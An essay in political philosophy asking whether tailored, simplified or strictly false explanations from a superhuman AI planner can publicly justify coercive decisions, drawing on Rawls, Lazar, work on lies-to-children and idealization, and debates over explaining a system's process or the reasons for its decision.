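# Simplified and tailored explanations of superhuman reasoning as public justification

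## What public justification asks of an explanation

Public justification is the requirement, endorsed by many political philosophers, that those who exercise power be able to defend it with reasons that the people subject to it can assess and accept. The idea descends from the social contract theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant, and it took its modern form in the early 1990s, mainly in the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. It is usually applied to coercion. A state that taxes, imprisons or evicts people makes them do what they may not want to do, and on this view it owes them a justification as well as a good result.

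These philosophers had human rulers in mind. An AI system might reason far beyond human ability, make decisions that bind people, and give each of them a short explanation fitted to what that person can follow. Such an explanation would leave out most of the reasoning and might simplify some of the rest into claims that are strictly false. Whether it could still count as a public justification depends heavily on which version of the requirement one holds, and it would meet some versions almost automatically.

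In a hypothetical case, a government hands the planning of a river valley to an AI system because it is far better at the job than any human planner. The system orders some households to move because of the risk of flooding and lets others stay. Anyone may read the system's full reasoning, but doing so would take a lifetime, so each household that has to move also receives a one-page explanation of the order. One household reads its page and finds it convincing.

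### Reasons that nobody has to state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* reduces the requirement to the principle that a coercive law is publicly justified if and only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when it has some support and nothing defeats it. People's reasons may differ. One family in the valley might have reason to accept the order because it fears for its children, another because it is tired of paying for flood repairs.

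The principle does not mention explanations. People can have a reason that nobody has explained to them. If the river really is going to destroy the house, the household plausibly has sufficient reason to leave, whether or not it receives the page. On this reading, providing the page is courteous but not necessary for public justification.

Most theorists add a test of which reasons count. The weakest, intelligibility, admits a reason if the public regards it as justified by the standards of the person who holds it. Accessibility, the most common test, requires that the public regard the reason as justified by shared standards. Shareability is stricter still and requires that the reason hold for everyone. Each test depends on what members of the public can see as justified, so a consideration that only the planner can weigh passes none of them as it stands.

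Theorists in this tradition ask what citizens would have reason to accept if they were better informed and thought more clearly than real people do, but they disagree about how far to idealize these citizens. With a superhuman planner, almost everything depends on how that dispute is settled. If the imagined household can read the planner's reasoning in an afternoon, a sound order counts as justified even if nobody in the valley understands it. If the household is only modestly idealized, the order's justification depends on the written explanation.

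### Rawls on legitimacy and publicity

*Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005; first published 1993) starts from the fact that people who reason freely in a free society come to hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines that no argument will reconcile. A state that justified its power by one of these doctrines would be imposing it on everyone else. The liberal principle of legitimacy therefore holds that officials exercise political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials every citizen, as a free and equal person, could reasonably be expected to accept, given "principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason".

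The phrase "common human reason" excluded nothing as long as every reasoner in politics was human, but the planner's reasoning may lie well outside it. Strictly, though, the phrase covers principles and ideals, and a citizen can share the ideal of protecting people from floods without being able to follow a flood forecast. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* notes, Rawls also limited the requirement to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and left legislators free to settle other questions on other grounds. It would be odd to exempt a relocation order, even if it might look like one of those other questions, because taking people out of their homes comes close enough to their basic liberties. Critics doubt that anyone can draw Rawls's line, since nearly everything a government does affects somebody's rights or resources, and Jonathan Quong, a later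 defender of public reason, applies the requirement to laws generally.

Rawls's full publicity condition requires that citizens know the complete justification of the principles that govern them, or that it at least be available to anyone who wants it. Kogelmann (2021), in *Putting the Philosopher in the Model*, points out the odd implication that everyone living in Rawls's just society must have access to *A Theory of Justice*, the book in which Rawls first worked out those principles. Kogelmann adds that interpretations of the condition vary widely, and that some criticisms people consider fatal to Rawls depend on interpretations one can reasonably reject.

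In the valley, it matters how we interpret "available". If it means only that citizens can obtain the text, the government has met the condition by putting a lifetime's reading on a public server. This seems too easy, and the arguments for public reason help to show why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) finds three of them in Rawls. One, based on political autonomy, is that citizens have a weighty interest in freely identifying with the constraints they live under, which they can do only if they understand and endorse the justification for them. A file that nobody can read does not help citizens understand that justification. Another appeals to civic friendship, the good that citizens share when they knowingly uphold just institutions together, much as the players in an orchestra share a performance.

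The remaining argument appeals to stability. People are more likely to support institutions they see as just, so a state that wants just institutions to last should justify them in terms people accept. This argument is weaker than it looks here, because stability depends on people seeing an institution as just, and a page that misled the household would give that impression as effectively as an honest one. Anyone who thinks the page must do more than promote stability has to rely on autonomy or friendship, and some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, deny that the interest in political autonomy is weighty enough to justify such a requirement.

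Rawls accepted a cruder standard of justice for the sake of publicity. He argued that principles should distribute goods such as income, rather than welfare, partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately, so citizens could not check whether their institutions were complying. A government that kept its human planners and turned down a better machine would be making much the same trade-off.

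G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Rawls, thought this was the wrong way to approach justice. A norm against husbands leaving the housework to their wives may be impossible to police, because nobody else can tell whether a husband who blames a bad back could really do more. Yet it seems a good norm, one that calls for an effort in good faith. Cohen has a point about norms between people who live together. But his point applies poorly to a household facing an order that the state will enforce, because the household would have to rely on the good faith of the party whose power is in question.

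### From publicity to explanation

Rawls's condition concerns the justification of basic principles and barely covers particular decisions or the systems behind them. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) makes a three-step argument that covers both. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, wrote it about the computational systems that governments and platforms already use to allocate welfare, inform bail decisions and remove posts.

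Good ends alone do not justify power over others, because such power is always in some tension with their liberty, with equality between persons, and with a community's ability to govern itself, even when the powerful choose well. It also matters how they use their power and by what right. To use it in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, they must keep within limits, apply publicly known rules consistently, and face people who can challenge and replace them. The right to use it at all (proper authority) comes from democratic authorisation. A planner that always ordered the correct households to move would meet only the requirement of good ends.

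The next step is the publicity requirement, which holds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar imagines a state that pursues good ends but whose citizens could never find out whether it kept to its own limits. They could not hold it to account for breaches they could not detect. Lazar argues that they also would not stand in a relation of equality to their rulers, because such a relation consists partly in people being able to tell that it exists. Like consent, authorisation is doubtful when uninformed, and people can hardly withdraw it if they cannot tell whether it is still in force.

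Lazar's best-known illustration is a town that uses a computer to pick a hundred residents at random as litter constables, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up litter you did not drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town tried to confer authority and failed. The conclusion seems right, but the example shows only that an official must be able to prove an appointment. A sealed letter would be enough proof, and the planner in the valley could produce the equivalent because the government appointed it by law.

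Lazar argues separately, from self-determination, that people also need access to the reasons behind decisions. Someone who makes every choice by horoscope, and by luck does well, is less self-determining than a person who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. A community that hands its decisions to a process it cannot understand is in the same position as the person with the horoscope. Self-determination is therefore a matter of degree, and Lazar closes an earlier version of the paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, by observing that legitimacy and authority are too. So a page might partly justify the order, and a better page might justify it more.

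Finally, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, because people need to understand how decisions were made, and by whom, to determine whether rulers act legitimately. Lazar defines explaining something as communicating information that enables an audience to reach a "justified understanding" of it. Followers of QAnon, the American conspiracy theory, no doubt feel that they understand American politics, but that feeling does not amount to justified understanding. What counts as justified understanding depends on the audience's purpose and abilities. Someone who wants to copy a Lego castle needs to know how it was put together, and an account that satisfies an expert may be impenetrable to anyone else.

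The household's conviction therefore shows little more than that it found the page convincing. The household might have reached a justified understanding, or it might be in the same state as the QAnon follower, and its members could find it hard to tell which.

Lazar argues that rulers owe explanations primarily to the political community. They must be able to explain a decision when asked, but they don't have to issue an explanation with every decision. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow the explanation, though Lazar rejects any duty to tailor it to each individual's capacities. Citizens need to know which rules the system applied, on what evidence, whether it treated like cases alike, who is responsible, whether a small change in the data would have overturned the result, and whether the system decided for the right reasons. They don't need every technical detail.

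Some of this is easy to explain on a page. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had been averaging their incomes, using a rule that Lazar reports had been held unconstitutional in the 1990s. Once the rule was public, anyone could see what was wrong with it without studying the software. The last two items on Lazar's list are harder because they concern the reasoning itself: whether a decision would stay the same if the data changed slightly, and whether it rests on considerations that ought to matter. A page can include answers to these questions, but the household in the valley would have to take them on trust.

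One might object that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a sick person would sensibly choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages that power usually lacks: trials that measure success, doctors whom patients have good reason to trust, and interests that largely coincide. The valley case has features of both medicine and power. Whether floods come gives the planner a record of sorts, though bad floods are rare, so the record would build slowly. But the order also sacrifices some people's homes for other people's safety, and no trial measures whether that is fair.

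The page also needs to do more than give good reasons for moving. Lazar distinguishes a mere justification, which covers why an act is permissible, from an explanation, which covers how and why it came about. A mere justification addresses only ends. A government could arrive at a defensible order through a forbidden rule or a bribe, and people couldn't learn this from a page that gave only good reasons for the order.

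### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Lazar argues that computational systems are hard to explain because of secrecy, complexity, and the strange mathematics of models that learn from data. Lazar insists, however, that the explanations legitimacy requires are still possible, but was writing about the systems of the early 2020s. A planner whose reasoning exceeds anything humans can do requires a further distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility, which Rost (2026) draws in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

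Reasoning is opaque when people cannot access it, either because somebody keeps it secret or because they lack the tools to read it. Rost's example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret, and the court required only that judges receive written warnings about its limits. The program is a fairly simple statistical model, and people could have followed it if the company had published it.

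Reasoning is incomprehensible when people have all of it in front of them and human minds still cannot follow it. Rost contrasts this with a judge's two-hundred-page opinion. Few people will read the opinion, but a diligent reader could follow it, because judge and reader think in broadly the same way. Even a diligent reader could not follow reasoning built from operations that human minds cannot perform.

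Better interpretability tools, which researchers use to try to read what goes on inside an AI system, can solve opacity but not incomprehensibility. They make hidden reasoning visible, but if that reasoning is beyond people, even perfect tools won't let anyone follow it. Rost therefore treats opacity as an engineering problem and incomprehensibility as a structural one. In Rost's view, superhuman authority fails the test of public reason because its reasoning is incomprehensible, though this verdict would change if the obstacle turned out to be opacity.

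Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case, arguing that a system that governs better because it performs operations humans cannot would lose its advantage if it had to reason in human terms. This is a little hasty, because a system can owe its advantage to speed, or to the number of possibilities it searches, and still reach an answer people can check. For example, the factors of a very large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them. How much of governing is like this is an open question.

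In the valley case, the full reasoning is by stipulation public and readable, but it is too long for the household to follow. A patient person might be able to understand each step, and a thousand readers could divide the text among them, but none of them would then grasp the whole argument. Steps that depended on concepts people do not have would be a worse problem, because extra readers would not help, and the planner's reasoning may well contain some of those too. Either way, the household will judge the order from one sheet of paper, and an inaccurate sheet could have persuaded it just as well. What must be true of the page, beyond its convincing the household, for it to justify the order?

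## Lies-to-children, idealizations and deceptions

The household's page will differ from the planner's reasoning, and some of its sentences will probably be false, strictly speaking. That alone does not make it unacceptable. Physics teachers and map designers routinely give false accounts, mostly with a clear conscience, and philosophers of science have argued for about twenty years over what justifies this.

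### Five ways to depart from the full account

An explainer can leave things out, and what remains may be entirely true. They can also describe something less precisely but still truthfully, as when a doctor reports a patient's average temperature for the day instead of every reading. An explainer who idealizes goes further and deliberately distorts the subject by assuming something about it that they know is false. A lie-to-children is a simplified and strictly false account that a teacher gives a learner as a step towards a better one. Deceiving people means trying to give them a false belief or to keep them in one they already have.

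Three familiar simplifications help distinguish lies-to-children, idealizations and deceptions. The Bohr model of the atom depicts electrons circling the nucleus like planets around the sun. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The London Tube map is a diagram of the city's underground railway.

| | Bohr atom | Ideal gas law | Tube map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out detail | Teaching only that atoms hold electrons at certain energies | Stating the law without mentioning what the gas smells like | Omitting the streets |
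| Coarser grain | Treating the nucleus as one lump of charge | Using temperature and pressure in place of the motion of each molecule | Drawing a station's platforms and passages as one mark |
| Idealizing | Sending the electrons round in circles | Assuming that molecules are points that never affect one another | Straightening the lines and evening out the distances |
| Lie-to-children | Yes, if quantum mechanics comes later | Sometimes, though physicists go on using it | No, because no better map follows |
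| Deceiving | A teacher who wants pupils to get atoms wrong | A supplier who uses the law to overstate what a high-pressure hydrogen tank holds | An estate agent who uses the map to make a distant flat look central |

The categories overlap. Whether an account distorts its subject depends on how closely it matches that subject. Whether it is a lie-to-children also depends on what the learner will be taught later, and whether it is a deception depends on the speaker's intent. The same drawing of the Bohr atom can therefore be an idealization, a lie-to-children or a deception, depending on who shows it to whom. The orbits were none of these when Niels Bohr proposed them in 1913, because he meant them seriously.

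Of the three, the Tube map is most like the household's page. Commuters use it for life and never move on to a better one. It misleads some visitors into taking a train from Leicester Square to Covent Garden, which are a few minutes' walk apart, but regular passengers know not to judge distances by it.

### Teachers and the word "lie"

The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart introduced the term "lie-to-children" in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994) for the myths that let a culture pass on its lore in a form that is good enough though not completely true. In *Figments of Reality* (1997), they broadened it to cover any description that people can grasp, arguing that the truth is far too complicated for limited minds. The definition that people now quote comes from *The Science of Discworld* (1999), which they wrote with the novelist Terry Pratchett. It describes a lie-to-children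 as a false statement that leads a child's mind towards a more accurate explanation, one the child can appreciate only after being "primed with the lie".

The 1997 definition is too broad to be useful, since it covers both good textbooks and propaganda. The 1999 definition requires that the learner's understanding improve.

The geophysicist Kim Kastens and her fifteen-year-old daughter took up the phrase in *Telling Lies to Children*, a blog post for science teachers (Kastens and Chayes, 2011). They concluded that one can hardly teach science to young children without simplifying in ways that somebody could call a lie. Teachers who replied disliked the label. One argued that approximations, such as teaching that the moon causes the tides, are attempts to understand, not to deceive, and that members of the public who already distrust scientists would hear the word "lie" and stop listening.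 Another accepted simplification but objected to "simplistic" accounts, which are cut down so far that they are no longer correct.

The objection holds for the tides. A teacher who mentions the moon but not the sun has left something out, and most of us would not call that lying. Teaching that orbits are circular is harder to defend because it is false.

In *Why I Teach My Students Things that are Incorrect*, Haan recalls that as a young physics professor he taught nothing he knew to be false, and when a topic was too hard he taught only the true parts of it. He came to think this was a mistake. Students who learn only that atoms hold electrons at certain energies may just memorize the words, or they may invent their own incorrect model of the atom and attach the words to it. He also tried adding disclaimers, but judging by exams and student journals, these mostly confused people. His solution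 was to teach the Bohr atom in full, tell students that it is a model, and spend class time on what models are. This is only one teacher's experience, but it suggests that when a lie-to-children is wrong, the problem is less its false content than presenting it as the final truth.

### What people count as a lie

Most philosophers who define lying today hold that a lie is an insincere assertion, one the speaker believes to be false, whether or not they want to deceive anyone. On that definition, a teacher who knows the Bohr model of the atom is false but presents it as true is lying, even if the motive is kind. Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) ran three experiments, reported in *Lying by explaining*, to test whether ordinary people agree.

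In the first, 120 British and American adults read about John, a physics teacher at a summer camp who teaches primary school children the Bohr model although he knows it is false. They also read about a teacher who gives a false account of evolution. Half the participants were told that the teachers simplified to avoid confusing their pupils, and the other half that they did so to deceive them. When John wanted to avoid confusion, 32 per cent agreed that he was lying, compared with 70 per cent when he wanted to deceive. For the evolution teacher, the figures were 43 and 78 per cent.

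The second experiment used new stories and another 119 people. When a teacher presented Newton's laws of motion as the truth, 37 per cent called it lying if he meant well and 78 per cent if he did not. When a teacher said the planets had circular orbits instead of elliptical ones, 57 and 90 per cent did. Gaszczyk and Krogulska suspect that people judged the circular orbits more harshly because the correct answer would have been so easy to give. If so, people excuse a lie-to-children partly because the truth would have been too hard for the pupil to understand.

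The effect is large and appears in every story, but motive was not quite the only thing that varied. The deceitful John also knows that teaching a better model would mean more work for him, so some readers may have been reacting to his laziness. In the second experiment, the deceitful versions repeat that the explanation is false, while the well-meaning versions mention it only once. A sizeable minority of readers called even the well-meaning teachers liars, and in the planets story at least half did.

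A third experiment, with 179 people, added a version that gave no motive. Participants judged that teacher about as leniently as the well-meaning one, which suggests that people give teachers the benefit of the doubt. The experiment doesn't show whether they would do the same for a government that is moving them out of their homes, since nobody in these stories had anything to lose by believing the falsehood.

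Gaszczyk and Krogulska think that definitions of lying need an extra condition to tell the two Johns apart. One candidate is the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's requirement that a liar aim to conceal information. Concealing information differs from withholding it, which need not deceive anyone, and the difference applies to omissions as well as false statements. Suppose a flood wall would have saved the household's street at greater cost, and the page does not mention it. Even if every sentence on the page were true, the omission would be deceptive if it was meant to stop people asking for a wall.

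### How a falsehood can help

A good motive may excuse a false account, but it does not explain how the account could help anyone understand a subject. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, calls some models felicitous falsehoods, each "an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not undermine its epistemic function". That function is mainly to help people understand a subject as a whole, and Elgin thinks a model can do this without being even approximately true.

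*Mirrors Without Warnings*, by Frigg and Nguyen, works through one of her examples, the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. The model describes a gene that comes in two versions, with frequencies *p* and *q*. If the population is infinite, mates at random, and undergoes no mutation, migration or selection, the next generation will carry the three possible pairings in the proportions *p*², 2*pq* and *q*². No population is infinite, or even nearly infinite. But biologists who want to know how much migration has changed a real population need to know what would have happened without it, and the model supplies that baseline. Assuming an infinite population rules out random drift, which would blur the baseline.

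Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, is more cautious. He holds that an idealized explanation may distort anything except difference-makers, the factors whose change or removal would change the outcome. An explanation of why a house flooded, for example, could misstate the colour of the front door but not the height of the ground. In his view, a scientist who sets an irrelevant factor to zero shows readers vividly that it is irrelevant, whereas an accurate description would leave them wondering whether it matters.

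The usual test case is the ideal gas law, which Doyle, Egan and colleagues describe as the front line of the whole debate. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out the derivation. It starts from a quantity called the partition function, a sum over every state the gas could be in, with *E* the energy of each state, *T* the temperature and *k* a constant of nature:

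Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

Now comes the false assumption, that the *N* particles of the gas do not interact. Each particle then has the whole volume *V* to itself, whatever the others are doing, so the volume enters the sum once for each particle:

Z = V^N · f(T)^N

Here f(T) collects everything that depends only on temperature. The pressure *P* is *kT* times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume. That rate is N/V, and the law follows:

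PV = NkT

Real molecules attract and repel one another. Physicists who drop the false assumption get a longer equation, the virial equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The term with *B* covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with *C* covers triplets, and so on. In a thin, hot gas the volume is large, all these terms are tiny, and the right-hand side is practically 1. Interactions then make no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so by Strevens's rule a physicist may pretend they do not exist.

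But compressing the same gas to a hundredth of its volume at the same temperature makes the pair term a hundred times larger and the triplet term ten thousand times larger. A pair correction of one part in a thousand, too small to notice, becomes one part in ten. At high pressure the interactions are difference-makers, so the sentence that was a legitimate idealization for the thin gas now wrongly presents them as irrelevant. How the rule applies also depends on the question. Even for a thin gas, explaining why it would turn to liquid if cooled requires the interactions, because particles that do not interact never condense into a liquid.

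The Bohr atom fits the rule badly. It gives the right wavelengths for the light that hydrogen emits, but it calculates them from electron orbits that do not exist, so it seems to distort the very thing that is supposed to explain the result. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues more generally that many of the best scientific models do not divide into accurate parts that matter and inaccurate parts that don't. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* suggests another way for such models to explain. Physically very different systems can show the same large-scale behaviour, so a model that misdescribes the details may still belong to the right family. Some physics may well work this way, but the standard would be far too lenient for the household's page, because a false story about the order would pass if it happened to predict the same evictions.

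### Whether the falsehood does the work

Sullivan and Khalifa deny that the falsehood in an idealization contributes anything to understanding. It makes a calculation easier or a feature easier to notice, which they count as mere convenience. A physicist could take the longer route of starting from the virial equation and showing that the extra terms vanish, without losing any understanding. The idealization works only because those terms vanish. If they didn't, the assumption would mislead everyone who used it. So whatever understanding people gain comes from the parts that are approximately true.

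Sullivan and Khalifa argue that making the right thing noticeable is not in itself a contribution, because illusions and prejudices can be just as noticeable as the results of careful inquiry. They imagine people who realise that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only because they believe that gas particles are a community of sentient beings who have banished Einstein. This belief leads them to a truth, but it would be strange to credit the belief with any value as knowledge.

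Their test is demanding outside physics. We know that the gas law is a safe simplification because someone has done the full calculation and compared the results. The household cannot work through the full reasoning, so it has only the simplified version and must rely on someone else to make the comparison. Strevens's rule has the same limitation, because only someone who already knows which factors make a difference can tell whether an explanation has distorted one of them.

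Frigg and Nguyen question whether the models are false. They present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: only what is true is acceptable as knowledge, we must take science literally, and much acceptable science is literally false. Elgin rejects the first claim, while Frigg and Nguyen reject the second. On their account, a model comes with a key, a rule for translating its features into claims about the world. On a world map with a scale of one millimetre to ten miles, Chicago and London are forty centimetres apart, and a reader who applies the scale concludes that the real cities are 4,000 miles apart. A car's wing mirror makes the traffic behind look further away than it is, but manufacturers engrave a warning on the glass that serves as a kind of key, so drivers who have read it can learn the truth from the distorted image.

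Treated this way, the Tube map is accurate. Londoners know its key, so they use the map to find the order of stations and where to change trains, but not to judge distance. The visitor at Leicester Square has the same map but doesn't know the key. Haan's lessons about the nature of models similarly teach students how to interpret the Bohr atom.

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik defends the use of falsehoods in explanations, arguing that the world is complicated and that people understand an event by seeing a pattern that accurate detail would hide. For example, biologists explain cooperation between species with game theory, on the false assumption that a strategy's spread depends only on its success. Including the genetics would make the explanation more accurate but narrower, and would hide the pattern that bacteria share with governments. Scientists keep such explanations even when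 more realistic ones are available, which would be hard to make sense of if the falsehoods were only a convenience.

A reader might doubt that this disagreement is deep, and Potochnik comes close to agreeing, since both sides accept that idealizations are valuable and that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy. It hardly matters to the household whether its understanding comes from the false sentences or from the true ones around them. The household needs an explanation whose false sentences don't misrepresent anything the order depends on, and it needs to know which sentences not to rely on.

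### Caricatures and myths

Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, adapt Strevens's idea to teaching. Their example is the standard university course on early modern philosophy, which divides philosophers into rationalists, who relied on reason, and empiricists, who relied on experience. Historians know that this division doesn't capture what happened, but it still frames most undergraduate courses. Walsh and Currie call a distortion a caricature if it improves students' understanding of the past or at least does it no harm. A myth undermines that understanding, even if it has other benefits, such as helping students learn philosophical skills. They conclude that teachers may use caricatures but should not make myths.

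An explanation that leaves people understanding less is a myth, even if it has other benefits. For example, a page that exaggerated the danger from the river might get the household out sooner and spare it weeks of worry, but the household would understand the evacuation order less well than before. *SIDEs* (2024) draws a similar line between idealization and deception in explanations of AI models.

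In *How to Justify Teaching False Science* (2008), Slater is less confident that anyone can reconcile false lessons with the duty to teach what is true. He thinks the accuracy of predictions from Newton's mechanics does not help much, since the underlying theory is still false. He argues that the conflict can be only partly resolved, and only if we change our idea of what science lessons are for. They should mainly help pupils understand how science works as a human activity and what sorts of facts scientists look for, and teach facts about the world second. A false theory can serve the main aim well, particularly if schools teach more history and philosophy of science alongside it.

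This defence does not apply in the valley. The household might well benefit from understanding generally how the planner works, but it asked about one order concerning one house, and illustrating the planner's method does not make a false answer to that question acceptable.

### From the classroom to the valley

Kastens and Chayes drew up criteria for the least harmful classroom simplifications. They prefer omissions to false statements, and they dislike anything that a later teacher will have to unteach. Chayes's second-grade teacher, for example, said that taking a bigger number away from a smaller one was impossible, which somebody later had to correct. A pupil who has heard only about the moon's part in the tides just needs to learn that there is more to it. They also want the teacher to know the fuller account, to choose the simplification on purpose, and to avoid contradictions that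 a pupil could spot and the teacher could not explain. A pupil told that raindrops act like little prisms, as in one of Chayes's lessons, might ask why so many of them make only one rainbow. Finally, they want a planned series of steps that research has shown to lead towards the proper account.

Drawing on these criteria and on the experiments, one can list what makes a lie-to-children acceptable in a classroom:

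- The pupil can correct it later, because the next course or the next book contains a better account.
- Other people can check it. Any physicist can open the textbook and see whether the simplification is a reasonable one.
- The teacher gains nothing by it. John's pupils can believe in circular orbits for years without John being any better off.
- The pupil knows, or could reasonably guess, that the account is simplified.

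Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, observes that the last of these usually holds in schools, since teachers often tell pupils that a theory is out of date, either when they teach it or later, and pupils come to expect this. Lepoutre also defends some falsehoods that lack this feature, when experts tell them to the public in politically urgent cases.

This condition could hold for the household too. The page can carry a notice that it is simplified and, better, a key listing what it ignores. Haan's experience with disclaimers gives reason to doubt that a notice alone would help much.

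What the adults in the valley seem most clearly to lack is later correction, since they will get no second page. But later correction may not be necessary. Many pupils give up physics at sixteen and believe in the Bohr atom for the rest of their lives, and hardly anyone thinks their teachers wronged them. Those pupils could have continued, and enough of their classmates did to keep the teachers honest. Perhaps what matters, then, is that there is a route to the fuller account and that some people have taken it. If the planner's reasoning is merely long, there is such a route, though no single person could finish it. If the reasoning depends on concepts that people do not have, there is no route, and "lie-to-children" is the wrong name for the page because its readers can never reach the fuller account.

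The pupils who gave up physics also lost nothing by their mistake. The household could lose its house and may have only a few weeks to appeal, so a correction years later would be of little use.

The condition about gain fails almost completely. A government that has ordered people to move wants them to go without argument, so it gains from every simplification that makes the order look more certain than it is. Officials could produce a misleading page without meaning to if they choose among several honest-looking drafts and keep the one that produces the fewest appeals.

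We must therefore rely mostly on other people to check the page. They could compare it with the steps the planner went through, or with the facts about the river and the house that make the order right or wrong. The page could be accurate about one of these while misrepresenting the other.

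## Faithful to the system's reasoning or to the reasons for its decision

Suppose the planner ordered the household to move because the drains in its street are very old. In the flood records the planner learned from, houses on old drains flooded more often than others, and it relied on that pattern without any account of why the pattern holds. The pattern holds because the town's first builders laid their drains along stream beds, so the oldest drains are on the lowest ground. The house stands on some of that ground, and a bad flood would fill it to the ceiling.

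The government could write a page telling the household that the planner based its decision on the age of the drains, which is accurate but hardly sounds like a reason to take somebody's home. It could instead write that the house stands on low ground and would flood. That is an excellent reason to move, but the height of the ground played no part in the planner's reasoning. Both pages would be true, as long as nobody presented the low ground as the planner's own reason.

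### Process and reasons

An explanation is faithful to the process if it correctly represents what led to the decision. It is faithful to the reasons if it correctly represents the considerations that make the decision right. The page about drains is faithful only to the process, and the page about low ground only to the reasons.

Philosophers of action similarly distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His motive fully explains why he donated, but he shouldn't have done so, since his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk. An AI system may have no motives in the ordinary sense. Its nearest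 equivalent to a motivating reason is the information and steps that produced its output.

Anyone with enough access can faithfully describe the process behind a terrible decision, but not the reasons that make it right, because there are none. A faithful account of the reasons must also do more than list true points in favour. For example, a page that mentioned the low ground but left out a new wall protecting the street would misrepresent the case for moving.

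### The case for caring only about the reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think the right that matters to people subject to automated decisions is a right to a justification rather than to an explanation of the process. They argue this partly because current tools describe the process badly. One popular tool, LIME, explains why a bank's system refused a loan by building a simple linear formula that would have refused the same applicant, then reporting how much weight the formula gives to income or debt. The formula imitates the system only for cases close to that one, and LIME would build a different formula for the next applicant.

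Even a perfect description of a system's reasoning might not help. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully public system for allocating donated kidneys that is fair except that it marks patients down for driving a red sports car. People trust it less because they can see how it works. A patient near the bottom of a kidney queue mainly wants to know whether the patients ahead have a better claim. Babic and colleagues take as their model the American appeal court, where judges ask whether the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion are sound. They don't investigate what really moved the trial judge unless there is something like evidence of a bribe.

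They also want people to write the justifications, because they doubt that a machine can work out from facts which moral principle should take priority. So they would probably not accept a page written by the planner. Savulescu's work with another philosopher, Anantharaman Muralidharan, offers more support for such a page. The two defend what they call algorithmic justifiability, a system's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. They imagine a second AI program that produces an argument for whatever the main system recommends, whether or not the argument resembles how the main system reached its recommendation. A human then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

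In one of their examples, Dave has late-stage cancer and his doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity. If Susan and Dave learned only that, they might well reject the recommendation. But the system was using ethnicity as a proxy for how much food matters to Dave. He comes from a culture in which food is central, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it, which chemotherapy would prevent. When the second program points this out, Susan realises that she overlooked it, and she and Dave can see for themselves that the recommendation is right.

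Good arguments could hide a biased system. A bank's program might reject a black applicant with a credit score of 680 because it is below 720, while rejecting similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal looks reasonable by itself. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that auditors can catch this by comparing the justifications across many cases. They doubt that studying the program's workings would do better, because in an unequal society even an accurate and unbiased predictor of repayment will make some use of race or factors correlated with it. Finding race in the workings therefore does not prove that the procedure is unfair.

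In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) take a similar view of science. Scientists explain their claims so that colleagues can test, dispute and build on them. These explanations aren't meant to report the scientists' own reasoning, which they can't reliably observe. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it fits the evidence, and would do so even if he had invented the daydream. Singer and Garzino Demo propose that teams of differently built AI models debate one another, with the transcript serving as the explanation.

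These arguments are persuasive about Susan and about chemists, who can judge a reason when given one. The arguments' implications are less clear for readers who can't judge the reasons they are given.

### The case for the process

Some defenders of opaque systems argue that people are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence of how poorly human decision-makers can account for their choices, and concludes that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure rejects this argument. According to Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Maclure derives a strong legal duty from Rawls's idea of public reason. Under this duty, organisations must be able to explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

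Maclure thinks that comparing an individual brain to a neural network is a mistake, because human reasoning in public life takes place within institutions. A judge may not know what led her to a decision, but she has to hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can reject. Maclure sees nothing comparable for opaque AI, because researchers cannot translate code into reasons that people can assess.

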